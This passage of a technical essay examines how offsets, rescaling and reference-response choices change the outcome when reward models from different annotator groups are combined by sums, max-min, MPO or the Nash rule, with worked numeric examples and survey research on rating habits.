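| Offset | Subtracted from A | Subtracted from B | Best single response | Group B's weight, β = 1 | Policy's share of a | Policy's share of f |
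|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | a | 0 | 24% | 9% |
| Mean | 0.5 | 2 | a | 0.07 | 24% | 17% |
| MPO | 0.62 | 8.21 | f | 0.34 | 10% | 76% |

The best single response is the one with the highest minimum reward across groups after the shift. This choice ignores the KL penalty, but the last three columns include it.

All three offsets have a rationale. Subtracting the minimum treats groups as equally well off when each gets its least favorite response, and MPO treats them as equally well off when each gets its ideal policy. Group B does well under MPO because, in its own points, it loses far more than group A when it doesn't get its ideal policy. That larger loss justifies favoring group B only if its points are worth as much as group A's, which shifting the scores cannot establish.

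### Overlapping ranges are not a shared scale

Wang and colleagues also claim that their offset projects every reward onto a "shared scale", so that different rewards become comparable. They worry that if one reward were lower than all the others for every response, max-min would depend largely on that reward. The offset does prevent this, because the average of $e^{\tilde r_g/\beta}$ over the starting model's responses is 1 for every group, so no group's shifted reward can be lower than another's for every response. Each group's shifted rewards also lie on both sides of zero, unless they are all zero, so the groups' ranges always overlap.

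Two groups' scores can overlap without being on a common scale. For each prompt, the operator subtracts a single number from all of a group's scores, which leaves the gaps between responses unchanged. In the example, group A's scores then run from −0.62 to 0.38 and group B's from −8.21 to 1.79, so the ranges are still 1 and 10 points wide.

The formal proposition behind the claim is also too strong as written. It states that, for any two groups, the second group gives at least one response a score within the first group's range. But group B's three distinct scores after the shift are −8.21, −6.21 and 1.79, and none is within group A's range. The proof covers only the case where all of one group's scores lie below all of the other's, and omits the case where some lie below the other group's range and the rest lie above it.

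Wang and colleagues offer the intuition that $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde r_g/\beta}$ is a probability and so lies between 0 and 1 for every reward. This caps a response's shifted score at $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is 1.79 in the example. But the cap is very high for long texts, because the starting model rarely produces any particular one. There is also no lower limit on the score.

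MPO removes the arbitrary offset but not the arbitrary scale, so a developer who wants equal ranges has to divide as well as subtract. Dividing group B's scores by 10 before applying the same operator changes the best single response from f back to a. The trained policy's share of f falls from 76% to 19%, just below a's 21%.

### MPO's solution as a product of policies

With this offset, the solution to the max-min problem has a compact form:

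$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \prod_g \pi_g(y\mid x)^{\lambda_g^*}, \qquad \lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_x \log \sum_y \prod_g \pi_g(y\mid x)^{\lambda_g}$$

This is the same weighted geometric mean that a weighted sum of rewards produces, except that an algorithm finds the exponents. The sum inside the logarithm equals 1 if the groups' policies are identical and shrinks as they become more different, so the algorithm chooses the weights for which the measured disagreement is largest. Wang and colleagues start from equal weights and adjust them using prompts from the dataset and responses from the starting model. They then combine the finished policies without further reinforcement learning.

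The main MPO experiment used three objectives, helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, rather than groups of people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's. The lowest of MPO's three win rates was 46.3% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 53.1% with $\beta = 0.5$. For a max-min model trained by reinforcement learning on z-scored rewards, the lowest win rates were 44.6% and 46.1%. The two methods also differ in their training algorithm and in where their rewards come from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the offset.

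In one max-min result, with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on humor fell to almost zero. Wang and colleagues explain that the model trained for harmlessness already scored well enough on humor to replace the humor model. An annotator group in the same position would be satisfied with the outcome but have almost no influence over it. By contrast, the worst-off group can receive nearly all the weight, however few members it has, and may gain from misreporting its preferences.

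### Which rules survive an unknown offset

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* takes the stricter position that if the data don't determine the offsets, a sound aggregation rule should give the same answer whatever they are. The paper considers any function $f$ that combines the groups' scores for a response into one score. Its Proposition 3.1 states that if $f$ ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the data, then, under mild conditions, $f$ must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

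The proof starts from the free constants. Let $\mathbf r(y)$ be the list of all groups' scores for response $y$, and let $\mathbf c$ contain one constant per group. If the rewards $\mathbf r$ fit the data, so do $\mathbf r + \mathbf c$. The next step requires the gap between two responses' combined scores to stay the same whatever the constants are:

$$f(\mathbf r(y)+\mathbf c)-f(\mathbf r(y')+\mathbf c) = f(\mathbf r(y))-f(\mathbf r(y'))$$

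Setting $\mathbf c = -\mathbf r(y')$ shows that the gap depends only on the differences between the two responses' scores. If there are enough possible responses, and $f$ is continuous or monotonic, then $f$ must be affine.

The middle step requires a slightly stronger assumption than the proposition's premise. The exponential of a weighted sum also ranks responses the same way whatever the constants are, even though it is not affine. But with this function, changing the constants multiplies all the combined scores by a common factor, which changes the KL-regularized policy. So $f$ must still be affine if the policy is trained with a KL penalty.

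The paper concludes that this rules out both max-min and the Nash rule. The conclusion is right for max-min on raw scores, as the switch from a to f shows. But the proposition covers only rules that evaluate each response using only its own scores. A footnote exempts the Borda count because a response's Borda score also depends on the scores of the alternatives.

Max-min with a proper zero point is also exempt. The quantity $r_g(x,y) - \min_{y'} r_g(x,y')$ does not depend on the constant in the reward model, and neither do scores shifted by the mean or by MPO's operator. Each version therefore gives the same answer for all rewards that differ only in their offsets. The proposition is a reason to fix the zero point before using max-min, but it does not help in choosing among the three zero points.

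A drawback of the exemption is that the result now depends on responses other than the ones being compared. The paper attributes the Borda count's instability to this kind of dependence. In one of the paper's examples, raising a third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

The argument also depends on knowing the scale of each group's scores. If the scale is unknown too, the only weighted sums that pass the same test are those that give all the weight to a single group, because doubling one group's scores can change how any other weighted sum ranks the responses. The proposition therefore gives a developer reason to prefer sums to max-min only if the developer already trusts the groups' scales.

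### The Nash rule and its fallback

The Nash rule handles an unknown scale better than the sum or the max-min rule. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares several bargaining rules and lists which are invariant to shifting and rescaling each party's payoffs. The Nash rule is invariant if the set of achievable payoffs is convex, as it is when policies can mix responses, but the sum and the max-min rule are not invariant.

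The reason is visible in the formula. If a developer multiplies group $g$'s scores by $k$ and adds $c$, its gain over the fallback becomes

$$(kV_g(\pi)+c)-(kd_g+c) = k\,(V_g(\pi)-d_g)$$

The constant cancels, and $k$ multiplies the whole product by the same amount for every policy. The same policy still wins.

Two implementation details can break this invariance. The first is the KL penalty, which makes scale matter again when it is subtracted from the product, because a larger $k$ increases the product relative to the penalty. A developer can avoid this by maximizing $\sum_g \log(V_g(\pi)-d_g)$ minus the penalty, where $k$ only adds the constant $\log k$.

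The fallback also has to be an outcome that the group's model scores, not a fixed number. If the fallback is fixed at zero, adding constants to the scores changes the result. In the six-response example without a KL penalty, the Nash rule with a fallback of zero produces response a 62.5% of the time and response f 37.5% of the time. Adding 2 points to every score in both groups makes the policy produce f every time. The logarithm is nearly straight far from zero, so adding large constants turns the Nash rule into something close to an equally weighted sum, which favors f here.

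With a suitable fallback, the Nash rule in effect does its own normalization. The policy that maximizes the product also maximizes a weighted sum in which group $g$'s weight is $1/(V_g(\pi^*)-d_g)$, one divided by its gain at the solution. Where min-max normalization divides by a group's range, the Nash rule divides by what the group actually gains. The choice of fallback is then the main thing left to decide. Zhong and colleagues use each group's lowest score, which they consider easy to compute, and mention the reward under a reference policy as an alternative. The table compares these choices in the same example, again without a KL penalty:

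| Fallback | Group A's fallback score | Group B's fallback score | Share of a | Share of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst response | 0 | 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Starting model, all six equally likely | 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 25% |
| Starting model, f half the time and the others 10% each | 0.3 | 5.2 | 45% | 55% |

Multiplying or dividing group B's scores by 10 changes none of the shares. Changing the fallback moves up to 30 percentage points.

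The starting model is the more natural fallback in one respect, because it is what everyone gets if the developer doesn't train at all. Using it guarantees that every group gains from training on average, according to its own reward model. But it also benefits groups that the starting model already favors. In the last row, group B begins with more than half of its maximum score, and the rule protects that advantage. If the starting model always produced f, group B would have nothing to gain, and the Nash rule would have no solution.

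Using the worst response as the zero point avoids this bias, since it doesn't depend on what the starting model tends to produce. It is less convincing as an outcome of failed bargaining, because groups have different worst responses and there may be no single outcome that gives every group its fallback score. It also offers little protection, because a policy can leave a group worse off than the starting model did and still count as a gain. It does come with a guarantee from bargaining theory, cited by Zhong and colleagues, that under convexity each of $M$ parties gets at least $1/M$ of its largest feasible gain. In the first row, group A gets 0.625 of a possible 1 and group B gets exactly 5 of a possible 10.

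The worst response is also harder to estimate. In Zhong and colleagues' analysis, a guarantee for the summed rewards requires data that cover the responses the best policy would choose. With this zero point, a guarantee for the Nash and max-min rules also requires data that cover each group's worst responses. A reasonably good language model may rarely generate such responses for annotators to see, and an error in a group's estimated minimum shifts all of that group's gains.

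It is less clear how often these choices matter in practice. Zhong and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Bakker and colleagues (2022) in which different welfare rules led to similar average ratings and similar outcomes for the most dissatisfied participants. They attribute this similarity to the particular data and object that the experiment neglected the zero point. Rules can agree when one response suits nearly everybody, but the six-response example has no such response, so its result depends heavily on the zero point.

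Max-min becomes invariant to each group's scale and offset, like the Nash rule, if the developer applies it to min-max normalized scores. Subtracting the minimum removes the offset, and dividing by the range removes the scale. When policies can mix responses, this matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule with each group's worst response as the fallback. Stastny and colleagues also list that rule as invariant. It gives every group the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the example, it produces response a 56% of the time and response f 44% of the time, which puts both groups 56% of the way from their worst score to their best.

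## How the choice of reference responses shifts weight

A range or standard deviation is calculated from a particular set of responses. A language model can produce an almost unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so a developer has to choose which ones to measure, called the reference responses. Adding or removing one can change a group's divisor, and therefore the group's weight in every other choice, even if the trained model never produces that response.

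### What developers measure over

If a developer measured each group's scores over all conceivable responses, the result would not depend on any particular model, but the highest and lowest scores would probably be reward model errors. Most strings of text are gibberish, and no annotator has judged anything like them.

Samples from the starting model are a practical substitute. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) normalizes its reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over such samples, to keep the reward scale consistent throughout training. Other methods, such as GRPO, use samples from the current version of the model in training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) z-scores two bonus rewards within each batch of new responses so that the two bonuses contribute comparably.

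Another option is to use the responses in the annotated dataset as the reference. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), earlier work shifted rewards so that their average over the dataset was zero for every prompt. With several annotator groups, this option is risky if the groups judged different responses, because the group that saw the more extreme ones will tend to have the wider reward range and so the smaller weight. None of these works combines annotator groups, but developers of group reward models have the same options.

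### A seventh response

Suppose the reference set in the six-response example gains a response g, which group A scores −3 and group B scores 0.

| Response | Group A | Group B | Min-max sum without g | Min-max sum with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | **1.2** | 1.2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| f | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | **1.75** |
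| g | −3 | 0 | – | 0 |

The winner changes from a to f, although g comes last and neither group wants it. Group A's range has grown from 1 to 4, so each of its original points now counts for a quarter as much. Its 1-point preference for a over f is unchanged but now adds only 0.25 to the total. Group B's range is still 10, so its effective weight relative to group A's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, well above the 1/8 at which f wins. A much milder dislike of g would have had the same effect, since f wins as soon as group A scores g below −0.25.

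Z-scoring has the same weakness. Adding a response that group A scores 0 and group B scores −10 changes its winner from f to a. Adding a response doesn't change how the raw sum ranks the others, because the raw sum doesn't divide the groups' scores.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The property that fails here is known in social choice theory as independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a system chooses option A over option B, adding another option should not make it choose B instead. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with noticing in 1951 that scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 makes the result sensitive to adding or deleting options that are worse for everyone.

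*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) demonstrates the failure in trained agents. Each agent has a credence, or degree of confidence, in each of several moral theories. Under variance voting, the agent converts each theory's scores to z-scores, weights them by its credence in that theory, and takes the action with the highest total.

In one experiment, a runaway trolley is about to hit X people. The agent can redirect it toward one person or do nothing. A second version of the problem adds a "doomsday" action that harms a large number of people. The theories' scores are:

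| | Redirect | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Neither theory favors doomsday, and the agent never chooses it. But adding this option changes the agent's choice from redirecting the trolley to doing nothing for many combinations of X and credence. Ecoffet and Lehman explain that both theories now use some of their voting power to oppose doomsday, and utilitarianism uses more.

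A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. It treats each episode as a single decision, with X drawn evenly between 1 and 10. Adding doomsday multiplies utilitarianism's standard deviation by about 54 and deontology's by 9. Without doomsday, an agent with equal credence in both theories would redirect the trolley to save more than about 6 people, but with doomsday it would need to save more than 32.

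One remedy is to delete every option that all parties agree is worse than some other option. This would remove doomsday, and also g, since both groups prefer a. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that doomsday would remain an option if a third theory favored it, however little credence the agent gave that theory. With many annotator groups, most responses will have at least one supporter, so this remedy would remove few of them.

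Deleting options can also remove useful information. In the six-response example, both groups rate a at least as high as b, c, d and e, so deleting those four leaves only a and f. Min-max normalization then gives each group's favorite a 1 and the other response a 0, so a and f each total 1, no matter how strongly either group prefers its favorite.

No normalization method avoids the problem entirely. Arrow's theorem implies that if a deterministic voting rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and respects unanimous preferences, a single party dictates the result. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that the same is true of normalization methods.

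### When an extra response is useful context

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that independence of irrelevant alternatives can be a bad requirement. In an example they borrow, four of five children prefer outcome x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to outcome y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure. The children's rankings of x and y favor x by four to one, but the difference in stakes shows up in how the four would rank other outcomes, such as ones in which they died themselves.

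Group A's strong dislike of response g may similarly suggest that the difference between a and f is minor by group A's own standards, in which case group A should perhaps have less say in choosing between them. The argument works best if g is a response that people could plausibly receive. If g is gibberish that the reward model happens to score very low, its score is not evidence of how much group A cares.

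Peitler and Schlag separate two requirements that Arrow's framework combines. The first is that the ranking should not depend on preferences about unavailable options, and the second is that removing an option should not change how the rest rank. Min-max normalization meets only the first requirement when applied over the available options, and only the second when applied over all possible options. A developer faces a similar choice between normalizing over only the responses sampled for a prompt and normalizing over a large, fixed reference set.

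They also prove that min-max normalization is the only method that satisfies their other axioms together with a weaker form of either requirement. The weaker forms cover only options that fall within the range of the remaining ones for every individual. Response g falls outside the range of the other responses for group A, so the weaker forms allow it to change the result.

### Copies and rare responses

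Adding a response whose scores fall within every group's range can affect z-scoring but not min-max normalization. Suppose the seventh response is a copy of f instead of g. The copy raises the standard deviation of group B's scores from 3.65 to 4.39 and barely changes group A's. Group B's relative weight under z-scoring falls from 0.137 to 0.113, so duplicating f makes it lose to a.

*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Ord and Krister Bykvist, illustrates this problem with two theories that have equal variances of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two identical ones changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories need rescaling. The book's solution is to give each option a size, which is divided when the option is split. Sampling from a language model does this automatically, because two wordings of f share the probability that f would otherwise have had. The drawback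 is that the groups' weights then depend on how often the model produces each response. If the starting model produced f twice as often as each other response, the effect would be the same as adding the copy.

Min-max normalization depends on which responses appear in the sample, but not on how often each one appears. If the model produces g 1% of the time, a sample of 8 responses includes it about 8% of the time, and a sample of 64 includes it 47% of the time. Group A's weight would therefore vary from one sample to the next and tend to be lower in larger samples.

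### One prompt at a time or all prompts together

A developer can compute a group's statistics separately for each prompt or once for all prompts. In the next example, one prompt asks how to treat a burn and the other asks how to format code. Nurses care a lot about the burn prompt and very little about the code prompt, and the reverse is true of programmers. The last two columns use equal nominal weights.

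| Prompt | Response | Nurses | Programmers | Sum, range per prompt | Sum, range over both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | p | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | **1.5** |
| Burn | q | 0 | 1 | **1.5** | 1.05 |
| Burn | r | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Code | s | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | **1.5** |
| Code | t | 1 | 0 | **1.5** | 1.05 |
| Code | u | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |

Nurses prefer p to q by 10 points on the burns prompt, but that is only half of their range for the prompt. Per-prompt scaling stretches the programmers' 1-point preference for q to the full range, so q wins. The groups' roles are reversed on the code prompt, and each group gets 1 point in total. Using one range for both prompts selects p and s instead, and each group gets 10 points. Z-scoring gives the same winners as min-max normalization in both cases.

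Per-prompt scaling is therefore worse here for both groups, by their own scores. Gustafsson makes the general point about moral theories in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. Several methods that avoid comparing theories directly, including variance normalization, can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory.

The problem is most severe when there are only two responses. Per-prompt normalization then reduces each group's opinion to a vote for one or the other, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives a similar result for GRPO with sampled batches of two. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that this can produce cycles. Suppose three groups have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first scores responses x, y and z as 0, 1 and 2, the second as 2, 0 and 1,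 and the third as 1, 2 and 0. When the responses are compared in pairs, y beats x by 0.7 to 0.3, z beats y by 0.7 to 0.3, and x beats z by 0.6 to 0.4. On one fixed scale, the weighted totals are 0.9 for x, 1.0 for y and 1.1 for z, so there is no cycle.

That article favors normalizing across all decisions, mainly because some decisions matter more to one theory than to another. *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion, even though MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both. It argues that if theories are truly incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake, and that nobody can survey all conceivable options. Neither argument has much force for group reward models, because saying that nurses care more about burns than about code compares nurses only with themselves, and a developer can score thousands of prompts automatically.

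A better argument for per-prompt scaling is that the spread of a reward model's scores may differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to how much people care. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports different reward scales for prompts that shared a template and differed only in what the writer was politely declining, such as a bid or a confidential tip. It z-scores the rewards for each prompt using the pre-trained model's distribution. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses per-prompt statistics in evaluation to remove differences in difficulty. But per-prompt scaling also magnifies trivial differences. *Rubric Curriculum RL* adds $10^{-6}$ to the divisor to prevent division by zero, but scores that differ by a thousandth of a point would still have almost full weight.

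Some methods use an intermediate scope. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a system to route queries to different language models, computes statistics for each dataset so that no single dataset dominates training. A developer of group reward models could do the same for each topic. This would preserve differences in how much a group cares about prompts within a topic but remove those between topics.

### Prompt offsets can inflate global statistics

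Global scaling needs one precaution, because the free constant in each prompt's scores can inflate a group's spread across prompts. The variance of all of a group's scores has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_g)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_y(r_g\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_y[r_g\mid x]\big)$$

The first part measures how much the group distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. The second measures how much the group's average score differs between prompts, which depends on those arbitrary constants. Adding 20 to all the nurses' scores for the burn prompt widens their overall range from 20 to 30, which reduces their effective weight by a third.

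Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing a common standard deviation solves this, because only the variance within prompts remains. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls a batch-level version of this method "two-step normalization". Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting also averages the variance within each situation instead of pooling all the scores. The equivalent for min-max normalization is to average the per-prompt ranges.

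### Statistics that move during training

If a developer samples the reference responses from the model being trained, the groups' weights change during training. As the model produces some responses more often and others less, the standard deviation of each group's scores changes, even if the reward models stay the same. When the model's responses all suit a group about equally well, the standard deviation of that group's scores shrinks, and dividing by it makes the small differences that remain count for more.

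This changes the outcome in the six-response example. With $\beta = 1$, the policy trained on z-scores gives f 34% of the time and a 28%. On that policy's responses, group B's standard deviation is 4.41 instead of 3.65, while group A's is almost the same. Group B's relative weight falls to 0.11, below the threshold, so the new combined score favors a. If the developer keeps retraining and remeasuring, the policy settles at about 32% for a and 25% for f.

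The weights may never settle. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which two theories with equal credence favor different first actions. Each action leads to a situation that raises the variance of the theory that favored it more than that of the other theory. The theory that favored the action then loses weight, so the agent switches to the other action, which reverses the variances and makes it switch back. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action repeats this cycle forever. Choosing each action half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture that a training method that allows random choices would find such a balance. In their main experiments, the variances did converge.

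Averaging over a longer period makes the changes more gradual. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) normalizes each reward against all earlier rewards for the same preference group, because a single sampled batch does not show what is typical for that group. However, a long history also includes responses from earlier versions of the model, which the current version may no longer produce.

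Fixing the statistics before training avoids the feedback. *Statistical normalization methods* recommends a similar approach for moral theories, because a person whose scale changes over time may make choices they know they will later regret. But a scale measured on the starting model can become outdated. If training leads to responses that the starting model almost never produced, the divisors no longer describe how much the groups disagree about what the model now says.

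## Groups with compressed score ranges

Whichever reference responses a developer chooses, some groups' scores will span a narrower range than others'. Min-max normalization and z-scoring stretch these compressed scores, which raises those groups' effective weight. Whether the groups deserve the extra weight depends on why their scores are close together.

Apart from noisy labels, a group's scores may span a narrow range for three main reasons. Its members may avoid the ends of any rating scale, giving a 4 where other people would give a 5. They may have no strong preference. Or the responses may hardly differ in what the group cares about, as when lawyers who care deeply about accuracy rate several answers that are all fairly accurate.

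### Three explanations for the same ratings

Suppose a group of lawyers rates responses a, b and c as 4, 3 and 2 on a five-point scale. Let $u(y)$ be how strongly they feel about response $y$, in a unit that means the same for every group, and let $h$ be the number of rating points they use per unit of feeling. A simple model of their ratings is

$$r(y) = 3 + h\,u(y)$$

The developer sees only the ratings, and all three causes can produce them:

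| Cause | Feelings about a, b, c | Rating points per unit | Ratings of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the ends of the scale | 2, 0, −2 | 0.5 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Mild preferences | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Responses of similar accuracy | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 4, 3, 2 |

Now suppose a group of journalists has the opposite preferences. Their feelings about a, b and c are −2, 0 and 2, and they use the whole scale, so their ratings are 1, 3 and 5. The lawyers have a nominal weight of 0.6 and the journalists 0.4.

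| Weighted total | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 2.8 | 3.0 | **3.2** |
| Ratings after min-max normalization | **0.6** | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Feelings, if the lawyers avoid the ends | **0.4** | 0 | −0.4 |
| Feelings, if the lawyers' preferences are mild | −0.2 | 0 | **0.2** |

Whether strength of feeling should count is a question of fairness. If it should, whether to normalize depends on why the lawyers' scores span a narrow range. If the lawyers are only avoiding the ends of the scale, the original ratings wrongly select c, and min-max normalization corrects the error. If their preferences are mild, normalization wrongly selects a, because it counts each unit of the lawyers' feeling twice as much as a unit of the journalists', before the nominal weights are applied.

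If the responses are merely similar in accuracy, stretching the ratings for this prompt causes the same error. Measuring the range over all prompts avoids it, as it did for the nurses and programmers. But more prompts don't help distinguish a rating habit from mild preferences, because both compress the ratings on every prompt.

Z-scoring has the same limitation. It cancels any constant factor, so it removes the habit $h$ but also any difference between groups in how strongly they feel overall.

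Collecting comparisons instead of ratings avoids part of the problem, since a person who never gives a 5 can still say which response is better. Converting ratings into comparisons afterwards is less effective. Someone who avoids the ends of the scale might rate five responses 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 instead of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Two of the ten possible comparisons are then ties, and rescaling the ratings can't recover which response the person preferred in each.

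### Rating habits in survey research

Survey researchers call these habits response styles. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* distinguishes an extreme response style, which is a tendency to choose the ends of a scale whatever the question, from a mild response style, which is a tendency to avoid them. Other response styles include favoring the midpoint and acquiescence, which means agreeing with most statements regardless of content.

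People clearly differ in these habits. *How Extreme Is It Anyways?* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,457 datasets from PISA, an international survey of students aged about 15. Each dataset contained one questionnaire scale from one country in one year, with at least 1,000 students. Of all the statistical models compared, the one that ignored extreme responding was never the best fit. The paper also cites a study in which failing to correct for extreme responding lowered the explained variance from 69.5% to 53.5%.

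Schoenmakers and colleagues point out that no level of extreme responding is neutral. Their models detect differences between people but can't show who uses the scale correctly. A developer can therefore try to put annotators on a common scale, but has no correct scale to aim for.

Response styles also differ across countries. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) studied 152,514 respondents in 22 countries. They found a general response style that combined more extreme responding with less midpoint responding and less acquiescence. Although they measured it on factual questions, it varied across countries in much the same way as a style previously measured on attitude questions.

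Such differences can change a study's conclusions. In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalyzed a study of 45 countries that had found that self-reported love increased with economic development up to a point and then declined. Adjusting for extreme responding shrank the standardized coefficient for this curve from −0.29 to −0.14, which was no longer credibly different from zero. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying more than one adjustment method, because the methods make different assumptions and none is clearly best.

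The evidence on age and education is less consistent. *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?* (2008) found that extreme responding in the World Values Survey rose with age and fell with education and income in most regions. The individual-level analysis in *Response styles in factual items* also linked the general response style to less education, lower literacy and being female. But *Relationships between personality traits and attitudes toward the sense of smell* cites earlier research in which younger people preferred the extremes. Kowalczyk, Mulak and Król (2016) call the links with gender, age and education inconclusive. They also found that adding a measure of extreme responding to several established World Values Survey results had no significant effect as long as the measure was uncorrelated with the outcome.

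*Personality, culture and extreme response style* used data from 173,075 people and found that personality predicted extreme responding better than the other variables it tested, including measures of national culture. All the effects were small. If most of the variation is between individuals rather than demographic groups, much of it will average out within a group, so a narrow range in the group's average scores is more likely to have another cause. Groups from different countries may be an exception.

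Normalization reduces the influence of a group that favors extreme scores. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* notes that an extreme response style inflates standard deviations. Z-scoring divides by the standard deviation, so it shrinks that group's scores more. Without normalization, the extreme scores would give the group extra weight.

### Ratings of AI output

There is less evidence about ratings of AI output, and most of it concerns individuals. Riley and colleagues compared two professionals who rated the same English-Chinese machine translations and found that their scores were distributed differently. After inspecting the data, they suspected that raters often disagreed about whether an error was minor or major. They did not compare raters by country, age or education.

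Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared demographic groups. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale to say how far they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped or helpful.

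Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of a higher rating were 27% above liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% above White participants'. If 50% of women rated a response above some toxicity level, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did.

These figures show how high each group's ratings were but not how widely they were spread. The analysis also merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", which hides any tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. The original five-point ratings would allow a direct test. However, the researchers screened for rushed answers by looking for participants who gave the same rating for all five qualities. This may have removed some people with strong response styles.

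When participants rated a response as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic 20.8% of the time. Ali and colleagues interpret this as evidence of complex trade-offs, but acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with most statements, could explain part of it.

### What Ali and colleagues' training experiments show

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of higher-rated and lower-rated responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' outputs for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

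The choice of annotators had modest effects. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups.

Changing the rating scale or the handling of disagreement had larger effects in some cases:

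| What varied | Version | Change in toxicity from the model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Handling of disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | Keep one rating at random | −0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale, and keeping every rating reduced it 53% more than majority vote. The amount of data also differed, because the two-point version dropped neutral ratings and the unanimous version dropped every response on which raters disagreed. But the amount of data alone doesn't explain the advantage over majority vote, because averaging also leaves one label per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Unlike majority vote,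 an average reflects how far the dissenting ratings were from the rest.

The scale experiment gives some indication of what compression loses. Its shorter scales merge points on the original one, much as a group does if it never distinguishes "agree" from "strongly agree", so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered if they had seen a shorter scale.

None of this tests normalization between groups. The researchers trained each model on one group's ratings or on the pooled ratings, and never combined separate group reward models. DPO also uses only the order of the ratings, so stretching all of a group's ratings by the same factor would not have affected the group-specific models. Because GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same standard, the scores don't measure how satisfied each group would be with the result.

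Ali and colleagues also trained models with GRPO, which needs numerical rewards. For emotional awareness, they converted the five ratings to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for every participant. A group that never gives the lowest or highest rating would have rewards between 0.2 and 0.8, or 60% of the full range. With evenly spaced values, it would have 50%. The conversion therefore changes how much a group's rating habits affect its rewards, even before normalization. When they trained models to reduce toxicity and improve emotional awareness together, GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and DPO by 0.159, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the conversion.

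### Shared anchor items

Having everyone rate the same reference items, called anchors, can separate how people habitually use a rating scale from how strongly they feel. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, people in 22 samples rated 30 hypothetical people from short descriptions. The samples clearly differed in how often they used the extreme and neutral categories. Correcting for this changed how the samples ranked on self-reported conscientiousness and how well the rankings predicted external criteria.

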